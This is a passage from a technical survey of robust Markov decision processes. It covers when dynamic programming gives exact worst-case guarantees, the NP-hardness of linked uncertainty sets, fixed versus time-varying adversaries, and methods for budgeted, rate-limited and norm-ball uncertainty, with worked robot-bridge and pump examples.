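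The same argument limits how short an exact certificate can be. Certifying a return above the threshold means proving that the map has no tour. Nobody knows a general way to write short proofs of this, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one. Weaker certificates are still easy to get. The return is at least 2.91 on every map of four towns by the Jensen argument, which doesn't require searching for a tour. Dynamic programming also gives a bound, but it can be much lower. If roads connect every pair of towns in both directions, the hull lets the adversary leave town 1 and then shuttle between two other towns forever. This reduces the bound to 1, the reward for the first visit.

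### When dynamic programming gives the exact worst case

The robot's hull bound is too low by a factor of four, but the bound might happen to be exact for other linked families. Grand-Clément and colleagues investigated which uncertainty sets always give an exact answer. The following theorem combines their result for convex sets with the extension to non-convex sets in Grand-Clément's notes.

For compact U, the robust Bellman equation gives the exact worst-case return over U for every stationary policy, reward function, starting distribution and discount factor in [0, 1), if and only if the convex hull of U is s-rectangular.

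The convex hull consists of the members of U and all their weighted averages. If U is already convex, the condition requires U itself to be s-rectangular. Grand-Clément proves a matching theorem for finding the best policy when the adversary may choose from the whole convex hull.

A small example shows why the theorem refers to the convex hull. In a model with two states and one action, let p be the probability of staying in the first state and q the probability of moving to it from the second. Suppose U consists of the four corners of the square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and its centre (½,½). This set isn't rectangular, because it contains (½,½) and (0,0) but not (0,½). But the centre doesn't affect the worst case, because some corner is always at least as bad. The convex hull is the full square, which is rectangular, so dynamic programming is exact.

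The proof relies on a condition called the simultaneous solvability property. It holds if, for every choice of weights on the model's transition probabilities, a single member of U minimizes the weighted sum of the probabilities in each state's rows, for all states at once. The robot's family fails this test. If the probability of success at each bridge has weight 1 and every other probability has weight 0, the sum is lowest at p = 0.2 for bridge A and at p = 0.8 for bridge B, and no constant wind gives both.

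A simple case shows why dynamic programming needs this property. Suppose the discount factor is 0, so that only the first move counts, the rewards are the prices, and the policy chooses every action with equal probability. The robust Bellman equation minimizes the expected reward in each state separately. If every state is equally likely to be the starting state, the true worst case is the lowest average over states that a single environment can produce. The average of the separate minima equals this value only if one environment attains the minimum in every state.

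The property is also sufficient for the bound from the hull to be exact. Let u be the list of values that solve the robust Bellman equation for some policy. Score each transition by its reward plus γ times the next state's value in u, weighted by the probability that the policy takes the action. By the property, some environment in U attains the minimum in every state at once. In that environment, u also satisfies the policy's ordinary Bellman equation, so u is the policy's actual return there and the bound is attained.

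The property is linked to rectangularity because it implies that every combination of rows from different members of U lies in the convex hull of U. Suppose that the property holds but some combination lies outside the hull. A standard result in geometry says that a flat surface separates a compact convex set from any point outside it. Here the surface gives a set of weights under which the outside combination has a strictly lower total than every member of U. But the property gives a member of U whose weighted sum is lowest in every state, so no combination can have a lower total, which is a contradiction.

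The theorem covers all rewards, but a certificate concerns one policy with given rewards. For that policy, dynamic programming may still give the exact worst case even when one parameter links several states. Suppose the wind helped the robot on both bridges or hindered it on both, so that each crossing succeeded with probability p. The set still wouldn't be rectangular, because p would link the two states. The expected return would be p², with a worst case of 0.04 at p = 0.2. Dynamic programming would also give 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04, because the same wind is worst at both bridges.

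This suggests a check to run after robust dynamic programming. The worst rows found for each state together form a kernel in the hull. If that kernel belongs to the original family, the bound is exact. If it doesn't, as with the robot's opposing winds, the bound may be too low, and the kernel shows which impossible combination is responsible. For some families, the bound is exact across a whole class of problems. With r-rectangular sets, for example, it is exact whenever the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

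The theorem also doesn't rule out other methods. Grand-Clément and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim robust MDPs are impossible to solve without dynamic programming. The one line of algebra that certified 0.16 for the robot used no Bellman equation.

### A finite list of environments

Evaluation is easy when the linked family is a list of k environments, such as models fitted to data from k sites. For a stationary policy, we can solve the ordinary linear equations once for each environment and take the lowest return. This gives the exact worst case over the list, however the environments differ. The certificate consists of k lists of values, and a checker can verify each against its own environment. It covers only the listed environments, so it does not bound the policy's return at a site whose probabilities lie between those of two listed sites.

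Finding the best policy for such a list is much harder. Li (2025) proves in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, even with two environments, it is NP-hard to find the best Markovian policy, meaning one that may use only the current state and the number of steps taken so far. The proof uses set partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

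In the simplest version, the policy makes one decision for each number w on the list. Choosing left adds w to the cost in the first environment and nothing in the second, and choosing right does the reverse. A policy that doesn't randomize therefore splits the numbers into two groups, and its total cost in each environment is the sum of one group. For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, going left for the 3 and right for the others gives a cost of 3 in both environments. The worst-case cost of such a policy can equal half the sum of all the numbers only if they can be split into two groups with equal sums.

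A policy that tosses a fair coin every time would get exactly half the total in both environments without solving the puzzle. Li closes this loophole by adding a second decision, with a possible extra cost, for each number. If x and y are the probabilities of going left at the two decisions, the expected costs in the two environments add up to

w + xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

The extra terms vanish only if the policy always goes left at one decision and right at the other. Randomizing therefore lowers performance, and the best worst case again depends on whether an equal division exists.

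A policy with memory can easily solve the simplest version of the problem. It can identify its environment from the cost of its first decision and avoid every cost after that. Li excludes such policies because the space needed to store them can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard for finite lists of environments in general. The result applies to stationary policies with costs between 0 and 1 per step, for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and any error smaller than 0.5γ³/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this bound is about 3.6, while the total cost can't exceed 10, so even a rough approximation is hard. The result doesn't fix the length of the list, so it leaves open how hard approximation is with exactly two environments.

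Uncertainty about the cost function can also link states. Kitamura and colleagues also consider an sa-rectangular set of transitions combined with a finite list of possible cost functions, and finding a nearly optimal policy is again NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any policy can keep several costs, such as energy use and collisions, below set limits in every environment. Checking a given policy against those limits is still easy, because robust dynamic programming can evaluate each cost separately.

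Local search doesn't get around these results. Projected subgradient descent, a popular method, starts with some policy and repeatedly adjusts it in a direction that lowers its worst-case cost. Earlier papers, including one by Kitamura and other coauthors, had claimed that with exact calculations this method comes close to the best policy for any compact uncertainty set. Kitamura and colleagues refute the claim with a model that has three states, two actions and two environments. Always choosing one action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always choosing the other has one of 0.505. A search that starts from the worse policy and takes small steps stays near it, because every small change raises the cost in at least one of the environments. Li had built a similar example a year earlier.

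All of these hardness results assume that P does not equal NP, which is still unproven. If the two are equal, every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly also has a fast algorithm, and the obstacles to evaluation and search described here disappear.

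## Does it matter whether the environment can change over time?

The hull's bound of 0.04 for the robot's two bridges is too low if the wind is constant, but it may be exactly right if the wind can change direction between crossings. Grand-Clément addresses the general question by comparing a fixed adversary, who keeps one kernel throughout, with three adversaries who can choose a new kernel at every step.

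### Three adversaries who can change the environment

All three know the policy and the whole history, and every kernel they use must come from the uncertainty set. They differ in how much of the current step they see before choosing:

- The action-aware adversary sees the current state and the action that the policy has just taken.
- The state-aware adversary sees the current state but must choose before the policy draws its action.
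- The delayed adversary must commit to a whole kernel before seeing the current state, and learns the state and action only afterwards.

The adversary gains from seeing the action only if the policy randomizes. In the earlier choice between two linked actions, the coin-tossing policy gets 75 against the state-aware adversary and 55 against the action-aware one. Seeing the state helps the adversary only if the uncertainty links several states. In an s-rectangular set, the transition probabilities for each state can be chosen independently, so the delayed adversary can choose the worst ones for every state in advance.

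An adversary with more information can always ignore it, and the delayed adversary can keep the same kernel forever. For any policy, the worst-case values therefore line up as follows:

action-aware ≤ state-aware ≤ delayed ≤ fixed

A bound proved against one of these adversaries also holds against everyone to the right.

### Why the hull gives the exact answer

For a compact uncertainty set U and a stationary policy π, Grand-Clément proves two equalities:

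worst case against the action-aware adversary = min of R(π, P) over the sa-rectangular hull of U

worst case against the state-aware adversary = min of R(π, P) over the s-rectangular hull of U

The right-hand sides are problems with a fixed adversary and a rectangular set, so robust dynamic programming solves them.

The proof for the state-aware adversary has two steps. First, this adversary uses only the rows for the current state, and U and its hull allow the same rows there, so replacing U by its hull changes nothing. Second, against a stationary policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, the adversarial MDP described earlier, in which it can choose differently on each visit to a state. Every such MDP has an optimal rule that makes the same choice on every visit, so this freedom doesn't help the adversary. Such a rule picks one set of rows for each state, which is a single kernel in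 the hull. The argument for the action-aware adversary is the same, except that the states of the adversary's MDP are state-action pairs.

For the robot, the adversary sets p = 0.2 at bridge A and p = 0.8 at bridge B, which makes the success rate exactly 0.04. Even the delayed adversary can achieve this, because the robot always starts at bridge A and one step later is either at bridge B or has fallen, in which case the wind no longer matters. If the wind can shift only a little between crossings, the worst case lies between 0.04 and the constant-wind worst case of 0.16, and computing it requires a model that limits how much the wind can change.

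The earlier test v ≤ Tv certifies a stationary policy against the state-aware, delayed and fixed adversaries, because each one-step inequality in its proof holds whichever rows apply that day. To cover the action-aware adversary too, T must take a separate minimum for each action. The pump's operator never randomizes, so this makes no difference to the pump's certificate of 4, which holds against all four adversaries. The certificate also remains valid if the wear probabilities drift with the seasons, as long as they stay within their ranges.

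When the hull's bound is exact for a fixed adversary, letting the environment change over time does not weaken the guarantee. For example, if the wind either helps on both bridges or hinders on both, the robot's guarantee is 0.04 whether or not the wind can change. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that fixed and time-varying adversaries are equivalent for families that dynamic programming handles exactly.

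### What learning is worth

The two equalities apply to stationary policies. A policy with memory can identify which environment it is in, but this helps only if the environment then stays the same.

Grand-Clément's earlier example with a good and a bad state shows how much is at stake. Call the starting state, to which the system returns every second step, the hub. Call the two kernels P¹, under which action a₁ leads to the good state, and P², under which a₂ does. Only the good state pays, and it pays 1, so rewards can arrive only at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. A decision-maker who knew the kernel would earn

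γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

which is 4.74 at γ = 0.9. The best stationary policy tosses a coin on every visit to the hub and earns half of this, which is the earlier figure of 2.37.

The adaptive policy tosses a coin only on the first visit and then commits to whichever action the result favours. Under either kernel, it earns

½γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = 0.45 + 3.84 = 4.29

Not knowing the kernel at the start costs only 0.45.

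The state-aware adversary makes the result of this test useless. However likely the policy is to take a₁ on a given visit, the adversary can pick a kernel that gives the policy at most a ½ chance of reaching the good state, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. The adaptive policy does far worse because its actions after the first visit are predictable, which lets the adversary send it to the bad state every time.

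| Policy | Guarantee against the fixed adversary | Guarantee against the state-aware adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin on every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Tests once, then commits | 4.29 | 0.45 |

Rectangularity doesn't remove this difference, since the set in the example is already s-rectangular. That set isn't convex, but we can make it convex by adding the kernels between P¹ and P². Then a₁ leads to the good state with probability p and a₂ with probability 1 − p, for any p from 0 to 1. After its test, the adaptive policy reaches the good state with probability p² + (1 − p)² on each later visit. This probability is lowest at p = ½, where the policy's total return is 2.37, no better than choosing actions by coin toss. The policy's guarantee against the state-aware adversary is still 0.45.

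*Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) shows that for any compact convex s-rectangular set, the best guarantee for the discounted return is the same against an adversary who keeps the environment fixed and one who changes it in response to the history. This result concerns the best policy, so someone certifying a given policy with memory, such as a controller that estimates its parameters as it runs, must still decide whether the environment can change, even if the set is rectangular and convex.

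*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) examines 36 combinations of what the policy and the adversary can remember, the shape of a rectangular set, and whether the policy may randomize. The robust Bellman equation gives the best guarantee in all but five. The paper attributes the failures to the policy's ability to learn something about the adversary and use it later. In one of the five, the policy may not randomize but remembers past states, while the adversary sees only the current state and the time. The policy can then randomize in effect by basing its actions on past random events that the adversary can't see.

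They advise choosing the adversary to suit the application. A fixed adversary is suitable when the real environment is an MDP with the same states as the model and probabilities that are unknown but constant. If something unrecorded affects the system, such as the temperature of the pump's bearings, the probability of tomorrow's state depends on more than today's recorded state. The environment then seems to the operator to depend on its history, and an adversary that can use the history covers that case. An adversary that is too strong leads to a policy that prepares for unrealistic cases.

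### An adversary who is one step behind

If one parameter governs several states, the delayed adversary has to guess the current state. Grand-Clément treats the adversary's task as a partially observed MDP, in which the decision-maker has only a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. The belief is easy to update here because the adversary learns the state s and action a after each step. Its belief about the next state is then the row P(s,a) it had chosen for that state and action.

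Let w(b) be the lowest expected return of a stationary policy when the adversary's belief is b. It satisfies

w(b) = min over P in U of Σₛ b(s) · Σₐ π(s,a) · [ expected reward under P(s,a) + γ·w(P(s,a)) ]

The minimum is now outside the sum over states, so the adversary must use one kernel for all states. The right-hand side is still a monotone contraction, but it now acts on functions of the belief. It has one fixed point, and any function that satisfies the equation with ≤ in place of = is a lower bound.

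In this problem, only the starting distribution and the rows of kernels in U can occur as beliefs, rather than the continuum that usually makes partially observed problems hard. For k environments with n states and m actions, there are at most knm + 1 beliefs, so a computer can solve the resulting finite MDP exactly.

Grand-Clément illustrates the effect with a process that moves between two states, left and right, and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. The policy has nothing to decide. The adversary chooses λ, the probability that the next state is the left one, and the same λ applies in both states. If the process starts on the left and λ is fixed, its return is

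λ + [γ/(1 − γ)] · [λ² + (1 − λ)²]

This is positive for every λ, and at γ = 0.9 its minimum is 4.99. But a delayed adversary can alternate between λ = 0 and λ = 1, so that the process changes sides at every step and earns nothing. The adversary doesn't need to see the current state, because each move is certain.

If a fair coin decides the starting side, the delayed adversary has to guess once. The average reward from the first step is ½ for any λ, and after that the adversary knows where the process is. The equation for w also gives ½, because its solution here is the smaller of the two probabilities in b.

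| Adversary | Return when starting on the left | Return when a coin picks the side |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4.99 | 5 |
| Delayed | 0 | 0.5 |
| State-aware | 0 | 0 |

Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows that the best policy against a delayed adversary may have to depend on time. The decision-maker is equally likely to start at a door or in a hall, and moving from the door to a goal gives a reward of 1. Under kernel P¹, action a₁ leads from the door to the goal and a₂ leads from the door to a dead end, while every action in the hall leads to the dead end. Under P², a₁ and a₂ swap effects at the door, and every action in the hall leads to the door. The discount factor is ½.

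At the first step, the adversary doesn't know where the decision-maker is. From then on every move is certain, so the adversary does know. The best the decision-maker can do on reaching the door from the hall is to toss a fair coin, which is worth ½. If z is the probability of taking a₁ at the door in the first step, the expected return is

- z/2 if the adversary starts with P¹
- (1 − z)/2 + ½ · ½ · ½ if the adversary starts with P²

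The last term multiplies the chance of starting in the hall by the discount factor and by the value of reaching the door. The two returns are equal at z = 5/8, which guarantees a return of 5/16. A stationary policy must use the same probability at both steps and can guarantee at most 3/10, at z = 3/5.

All four adversaries lead to different guarantees in this problem:

| Adversary | Best guarantee |
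|---|---|
| Action-aware | 0 |
| State-aware | 1/4 |
| Delayed | 5/16 |
| Fixed | 3/8 |

The action-aware adversary can block every route to the goal. The state-aware adversary uses P¹ in the hall, so the decision-maker can reach the goal only by starting at the door, where a coin toss succeeds half the time. Against the fixed adversary, a decision-maker who arrives at the door from the hall knows that the kernel is P². It then takes a₂ and always reaches the goal, so the last term doubles to ¼ and the best z becomes ¾.

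### Stochastic games

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In the zero-sum version, two players with opposite interests choose moves in each state, and their moves determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. A robust MDP with a rectangular set is such a game if we treat the adversary's choice of rows as a move. Rectangularity means that the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states, which is the usual rule for players in a stochastic game.

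An sa-rectangular problem is a game in which the decision-maker picks an action, then the adversary sees it and picks the row. Each step of the original problem takes two turns, so the discount factor per turn is √γ. In a convex s-rectangular problem, the players move simultaneously, so the best policy may need to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The players in a stochastic game see each other's past moves, whereas the decision-maker in a robust MDP sees only the next state, not the probabilities that produced it. For example, a robot that crosses a bridge doesn't find out what p was. Both players in a game can also use memory, which a fixed adversary cannot. With discounting, neither difference affects the best guarantee in the compact sa-rectangular case or the compact convex s-rectangular case, because both players then have optimal strategies that ignore the past.

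### Kernels drawn afresh at every step

Players in a game can also randomize. Suppose the adversary in the hub example secretly tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between P¹ and P². Each action then leads to the good state half the time, as it would under the single kernel halfway between them.

The same reasoning applies to distributionally robust MDPs, where the adversary chooses one of an allowed set of probability distributions over kernels. At every step, a new kernel is drawn from that distribution, independently of the past, and the decision-maker doesn't see it. Grand-Clément proves that the expected return depends only on the average kernel. Because the draws are independent, the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a is the average of P(s,a,s′) over the distribution.

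The problem therefore reduces to a robust MDP whose environments are the average kernels. The usual models let the adversary choose a separate distribution for each state, which makes the set of average kernels s-rectangular. If this set is also compact and convex, some stationary policy is optimal, and the best guarantee is the same whether the adversary keeps one distribution or picks a new one at every step.

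In the bridge example, suppose the wind is redrawn at random before each crossing, with p averaging ½. The robot then succeeds with probability ½ · ½ = 0.25, however widely p varies. If the wind is instead drawn once per trip, the expected return is the average of p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 minus the variance of p. When p is uniform between 0.2 and 0.8, the expected return is 0.22, as in the introduction.

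If the kernel is drawn once and then stays fixed, the decision-maker can also learn about it, which makes planning much harder. Finding the policy with the highest average return is NP-hard even for two equally likely kernels.

### Long-run average reward

For systems that run indefinitely, such as a queue or a power grid, the average reward per step is often a more natural measure than a discounted sum. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille show that, for a stationary policy and a compact s-rectangular set, the lowest average is still the same for fixed and time-varying adversaries, although a worst environment may not exist.

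In their example, a process starts in a state with reward 0. At each step it leaves with probability α, moving to a state with reward −1 forever with probability β and to a state with reward 0 forever with probability α − β. The adversary can choose any α from 0 to 1 and any β up to α(1 − α). If α is positive, the process eventually leaves, and its long-run average reward is −β/α, which the adversary can lower to −(1 − α), or −0.99 at α = 0.01. But at α = 0 the process never leaves, and the average is 0. The worst-case value is therefore −1, and no environment attains it. The adversary approaches −1 by moving α toward 0, so a tester who tried the limiting environment, α = 0, would measure 0 instead of −1. With discounting, a very slow departure does little harm, so a worst environment exists. Its α is 0.24 at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 0.09 at γ = 0.99.

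Whether the environment can change over time matters more when searching for the best policy than when certifying a given one. For compact sa-rectangular sets, a deterministic stationary policy is still optimal, and its guarantee is the same against fixed and history-dependent adversaries. For s-rectangular sets, even compact convex ones, an optimal policy may not exist or may need memory.

Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, study a version of the robust Bellman equation for the case where the best average reward is the same from every starting state. A solution, if one exists, gives the best guarantee against an adversary who uses the history. A policy with memory may be able to guarantee more against a fixed adversary, but results about games don't directly settle whether it can. Mertens and Neyman proved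 that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a well-defined long-run value, but the strategies used to establish it can depend on the opponent's past moves, and a fixed adversary can't react to those moves.

If the environment is fixed, learning doesn't reduce the long-run average reward. In the hub example, tossing a coin on every visit earns an average of ¼ per step, while the adaptive policy earns ½, because a single test has no effect on an infinite average. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, extend this to sets that link states in any way. They use regret, the total reward that a policy loses by not knowing the kernel in advance. If a policy's expected regret over T steps has a bound that grows more slowly than T and holds for every kernel in the set, the loss per step goes to zero. The policy then guarantees the best average that a policy knowing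 the kernel could earn in the least favourable environment. No policy can guarantee more, because none can earn more in that environment.

Such policies exist if every kernel in the set is weakly communicating, which roughly means that no mistake is permanent. The bridges fail this condition because a robot that has fallen can't use what it has learned. Even when the condition holds, short-run results can be poor. Standard learning algorithms keep exploring, and their cumulative shortfall against the guaranteed average can grow without limit. Wang and Si construct a policy whose expected shortfall stays below a constant. It follows the best policy for a candidate worst kernel, keeps testing whether the data fit that kernel, and switches to a learning algorithm if they don't.

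These results hold only if the kernel stays fixed. Against the state-aware adversary in the hub example, the adaptive policy's long-run average is 0, while the coin-tossing policy's is still ¼.

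## Which families with linked parameters can still be certified?

Exact certification of linked families is NP-hard in general, so no fast method can handle them all unless P = NP, but a particular family may have a structure that makes it easier. Plain dynamic programming is exact for all rewards only if the family's convex hull is s-rectangular, so a method that accounts for a link has to restrict the rewards, store more in the state or do without the recursion. Such a method is worth using only if it certifies more than the rectangular hull does, because the hull's bound is always valid and usually quick to compute.

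### Shared factors

A patient's illness may follow a fast or a slow course. Doctors might know how likely each course is for a given state of health and treatment, but not exactly which state of health each course leads to. The model in *Robust Markov Decision Process* describes links of this kind. Each course is a factor, meaning a probability distribution over next states, and every row of the kernel is a weighted average of the same r factors:

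P(s,a) = u₁(s,a)·w¹ + u₂(s,a)·w² + … + uᵣ(s,a)·wʳ

The weights u are known, and each uncertain factor w varies within its own set, independently of the other factors. Researchers call such a family r-rectangular. It is usually not rectangular in the ordinary sense, because changing one factor alters many rows at once.

If the reward depends only on the current state and action, robust dynamic programming still gives the exact worst case. The adversary minimizes the next state's expected value, which is a weighted average of the factors' expected values. The weights are never negative, so the adversary does best by minimizing each factor's expected value, whatever the current state and action. The same choice of factors is therefore worst for every state and action, and the resulting kernel belongs to the family.

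Grand-Clément gives an equivalent model with r extra states, one for each factor. The process moves from its current state to factor i with the known probability, then from factor i to the next state with an uncertain probability. One round of value iteration on this model requires r inner minimizations instead of one for each state-action pair.

The worst case is then the same as over the sa-rectangular hull, so accounting for the shared factors doesn't raise the certificate. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that such sets can be useful for describing uncertainty but don't lead to a different assessment of a policy. If we give the robot its reward in the far-side state, the reward doesn't depend on the next state, but the hull's bound is still too low by a factor of four. The robot's bridges therefore can't be r-rectangular.

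If the reward depends on the next state, the worst-case choice of a factor may differ between states, and evaluation becomes NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément's proof, which he credits ChatGPT with finding, starts from a network of acquaintances in which each person is a state. At every step, the process moves to a person drawn from the same distribution p, regardless of who the current person is. The reward is 0 if the current and next person know each other and 1 if they are strangers or the same person.

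The adversary chooses p, and by a theorem of Motzkin and Straus it can do no better than to spread the probability evenly over the largest group of people who all know each other. If this group has k members, the process draws the same person twice in a row with probability 1/k, so the expected reward per step is 1/k. Computing the worst case therefore means finding the size of the largest such group, which is the NP-hard clique problem. The hull lets the adversary pick a different distribution for each current person, so the hull's bound is 0 if everyone knows someone.

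Storing the previous person in the state would make the reward independent of the next state, but the family would no longer be r-rectangular. The next pair has to begin with the current person, so each current person would need a separate factor, and these factors would all be copies of the same p.

Finding a good policy also gets harder, because the best stationary policy may no longer be optimal. In a two-state, one-factor example from Grand-Clément, the best stationary policy guarantees −3.33 at γ = 0.9. A policy that observes one transition and then acts as if later transitions will favour the same state guarantees −2.66.

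### A budget of deviations

Rare disturbances need a different kind of link between parameters. A machine may have a few bad days, but it is unlikely that every day will be bad. In 2012 Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a model for this called "lightning does not strike twice". The environment follows a nominal kernel, which is the best estimate of its dynamics, except that the adversary may depart from it at most k times along any trajectory.

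Suppose that on a normal day a sound pump stays sound with probability 0.8 and a worn pump stays worn with probability 0.65. On a bad day, these probabilities can take any value in their earlier ranges. The operator never services the pump. Let W_j(s) be the worst-case value in state s with j bad days left. While the pump is running, W_j(s) is the lower of

- 1 + γ · (expected W_j of the next state on a normal day)
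- 1 + γ · (lowest expected W_{j−1} of the next state on a bad day)

With no bad days left, only the first line applies. At γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Bad days allowed | Worn pump | Sound pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.41 | 5.12 |
| 1 | 2.08 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 4.63 |
| Any number | 1.82 | 4.03 |

The last row repeats the certificate for the rectangular set. The remaining budget is now part of the state, so the model needs k + 1 copies of every original state, which is a modest increase in size when k is small.

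The original model also assumes that the agent sees which probabilities the adversary used at each past step, and so knows how much of the budget is left. Grand-Clément questions this, because an agent normally observes only the states. If a pump is in good condition one day and worn the next morning, the operator can't tell whether the chance of that was 0.2 or 0.3. The agent can be certain of a deviation only when it sees a transition that is impossible under the nominal kernel.

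The objection matters when searching for a policy, because the best policy in this model may depend on the remaining budget, and an operator who cannot see the budget cannot carry out such a policy. It does not affect the pump's certificate, because the operator's policy ignores the budget and only the adversary has to track it. A designer can therefore search for a policy that uses the budget, replace it with one that uses only the visible state, and evaluate the replacement against the same adversary.

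The same authors later generalized the budget to k-rectangular sets, for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps and visit each state at most once. When parameters are linked, the adversary's choice of rows for some states limits its choices in the others. A family is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, earlier choices can leave at most k different sets of options. The only addition the state then needs is a label for the set that currently applies. Ordinary s-rectangular sets have k = 1, and a budget of K deviations gives k = K + 1.

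If the robot's wind can take only the seven values 0.2, 0.3, …, 0.8, the bridges are k-rectangular with k = 8. At bridge B, the adversary can choose any of the seven values if it hasn't yet committed to one, and otherwise only the value it chose earlier, so there are eight possible sets of options. Dynamic programming with a label recording which set applies gives the correct 0.16. A continuous range of winds requires infinitely many labels.

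However, the adversary in this model is still stronger than a fixed one, because its choices have to fit a single member of the family only along the trajectory that occurs. In the earlier example, a coin picks the starting state, X or Y, and both rewards depend on the same p. No trajectory visits both states, so this adversary can use p = 1 in X and p = 0 in Y. The policy that tosses a coin in Y is then worth −0.25, the same as over the hull, although its guarantee against a fixed adversary is 0.25.

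### Limits on the rate of change

A wind that drifts slowly is neither constant nor free to jump. To model it, we can store the current value θ of the parameter in the state and let the adversary move it by at most δ per step:

W(s, θ) = min over θ′ within δ of θ of [ expected reward under θ′ + γ · expected W(s′, θ′) ]

The adversary's options now depend only on the enlarged state (s, θ), so the enlarged problem is rectangular.

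Suppose the robot's wind parameter can move by at most 0.1 between the bridges. If it is p at bridge A, it is at most p + 0.1 at bridge B, so for p up to 0.7 the success rate is at least

p(0.9 − p) = 0.14 + (p − 0.2)(0.7 − p)

which is never below 0.14. For p above 0.7, the parameter at bridge B still can't exceed 0.8, so the success rate is at least 0.2p, which is more than 0.14. The worst case is exactly 0.14, with p = 0.2 at the first bridge and 0.3 at the second.

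This advantage over the hull shrinks as the time between the linked states grows. If the second crossing comes m steps after the first, the worst case is 0.2 · (0.8 − 0.1m), for m up to 6. This is 0.10 after three steps and 0.04 after six. In six steps the wind can cross its whole range, so the rate limit no longer helps.

Because θ is continuous, a computer has to divide its range into cells. Rounding θ to the nearest cell centre could rule out a move that is possible in the real environment, and the bound would then be unsafe. The calculation stays valid if the adversary may use any value in its current cell and move to any cell reachable from some value in that cell.

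*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) applies the idea to training. In its 1,000-step episodes, physical parameters, such as the mass of a simulated robot's leg, changed at random or along linear, exponential, logarithmic or cosine curves. In every environment, agents trained against gradually changing parameters did better than all the baselines except a version of the method that could see the true parameters. The returns were measured under particular patterns of change, so they suggest that such training helps but don't give a lower bound on worst-case performance.

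### Norm balls over the whole kernel

A limit on the total error in the kernel also links parameters. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.5 on each bridge, and the true chances can be lower by x and y. If x + y can be at most 0.3, the adversary does best to lower one chance by the full 0.3, which makes the chance of success on both bridges 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.10. If instead x² + y² can be at most 0.3², it does best to lower both chances by 0.212, which gives 0.083. The hull of either set allows both chances to fall by 0.3, which gives 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04.

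In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study sets of this type, in which each kernel is at most β from the estimate in an L_p norm. The L₁ norm sums the absolute errors, and the L₂ norm is ordinary distance. The researchers argue that the hull is far too large in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only about 0.25% of the smallest cube around it. Volume is a rough guide because a certificate depends on the single worst kernel, but the cube's corners are also more than three times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

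Their method first fixes how the total error is divided among the rows. Each division b leaves an sa-rectangular set, which is much easier to handle, and the original ball is the union of these sets over all divisions. In each of them, the worst kernel shifts probability in the same direction k in every row, by an amount proportional to that row's share of the error. Such a simple change makes it possible to write the return under the worst kernel in terms of quantities from the estimated kernel:

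worst-case return = estimated return − γ · max over b and k of (k·v)(d·b) / (1 + γ k·v_b)

Here v lists the states' values, d lists the expected discounted visits to each state, and v_b lists the values the states would have if each state's reward were its share of the error. In d·b and v_b, a state's share is an average over the policy's actions. The adversary gains by putting error in states the policy visits often and by shifting probability away from high-value states.

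The maximum of this ratio is the penalty for uncertainty. A binary search finds it by repeatedly testing whether the penalty can reach a given level λ, halving the remaining interval each time. Each test requires maximizing a convex function over all divisions b, and the norm determines how hard that is. For the L₁ norm, the convex function is largest at a corner of the set of divisions, where one state-action pair receives the entire error, so a computer can try the pairs one at a time. *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets*, the version the same team presented at NeurIPS in 2025, describes this as the first polynomial-time evaluation algorithm for L₁ balls without rectangularity.

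The earlier preprint also argues that the known NP-hardness proof doesn't apply to other norms, because the proof relies on sets with many linear constraints. This doesn't prove that evaluation is easy for those norms. For the L₂ norm, Kumar and colleagues use an eigenvalue method that only approximates the maximum from below. It can therefore understate the penalty and overstate the worst-case return, so its output is not a certificate. Allowing negative shares of error as well would give a valid bound. The maximum is then β times the matrix's largest singular value, which is at least as large as the true penalty.

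Kumar and colleagues gave four methods the same computing time on L₂ problems with eight actions and various numbers of states. Their binary search found much larger penalties than random sampling of kernels. A standard local optimizer did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution. All four methods estimate the penalty from below, so the comparison shows which methods are better at finding bad environments, but not how close any of them came to the true worst case.

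The theory also assumes that the radius β is small enough that no probability in the ball becomes negative. This excludes any model with an impossible transition, such as one where a broken pump can't repair itself.

### Families with only a few parameters

When one or two numbers determine the whole kernel, a certifier can turn testing into a proof by adding a bound on how fast the return changes between tests. For the robot, the slope of p(1 − p) is 1 − 2p, which is never steeper than 0.6 in the allowed range. Tests at p = 0.2, 0.3, …, 0.8 give a lowest return of 0.16. Every other p is within 0.05 of a tested value, so its return is at least

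0.16 − 0.6 · 0.05 = 0.13

Using the tests on both sides of each gap improves the bound. The returns at 0.2 and 0.3 are 0.16 and 0.21, so a function with slope at most 0.6 can't fall below 0.155 between them. The other gaps give the same bound or a higher one.

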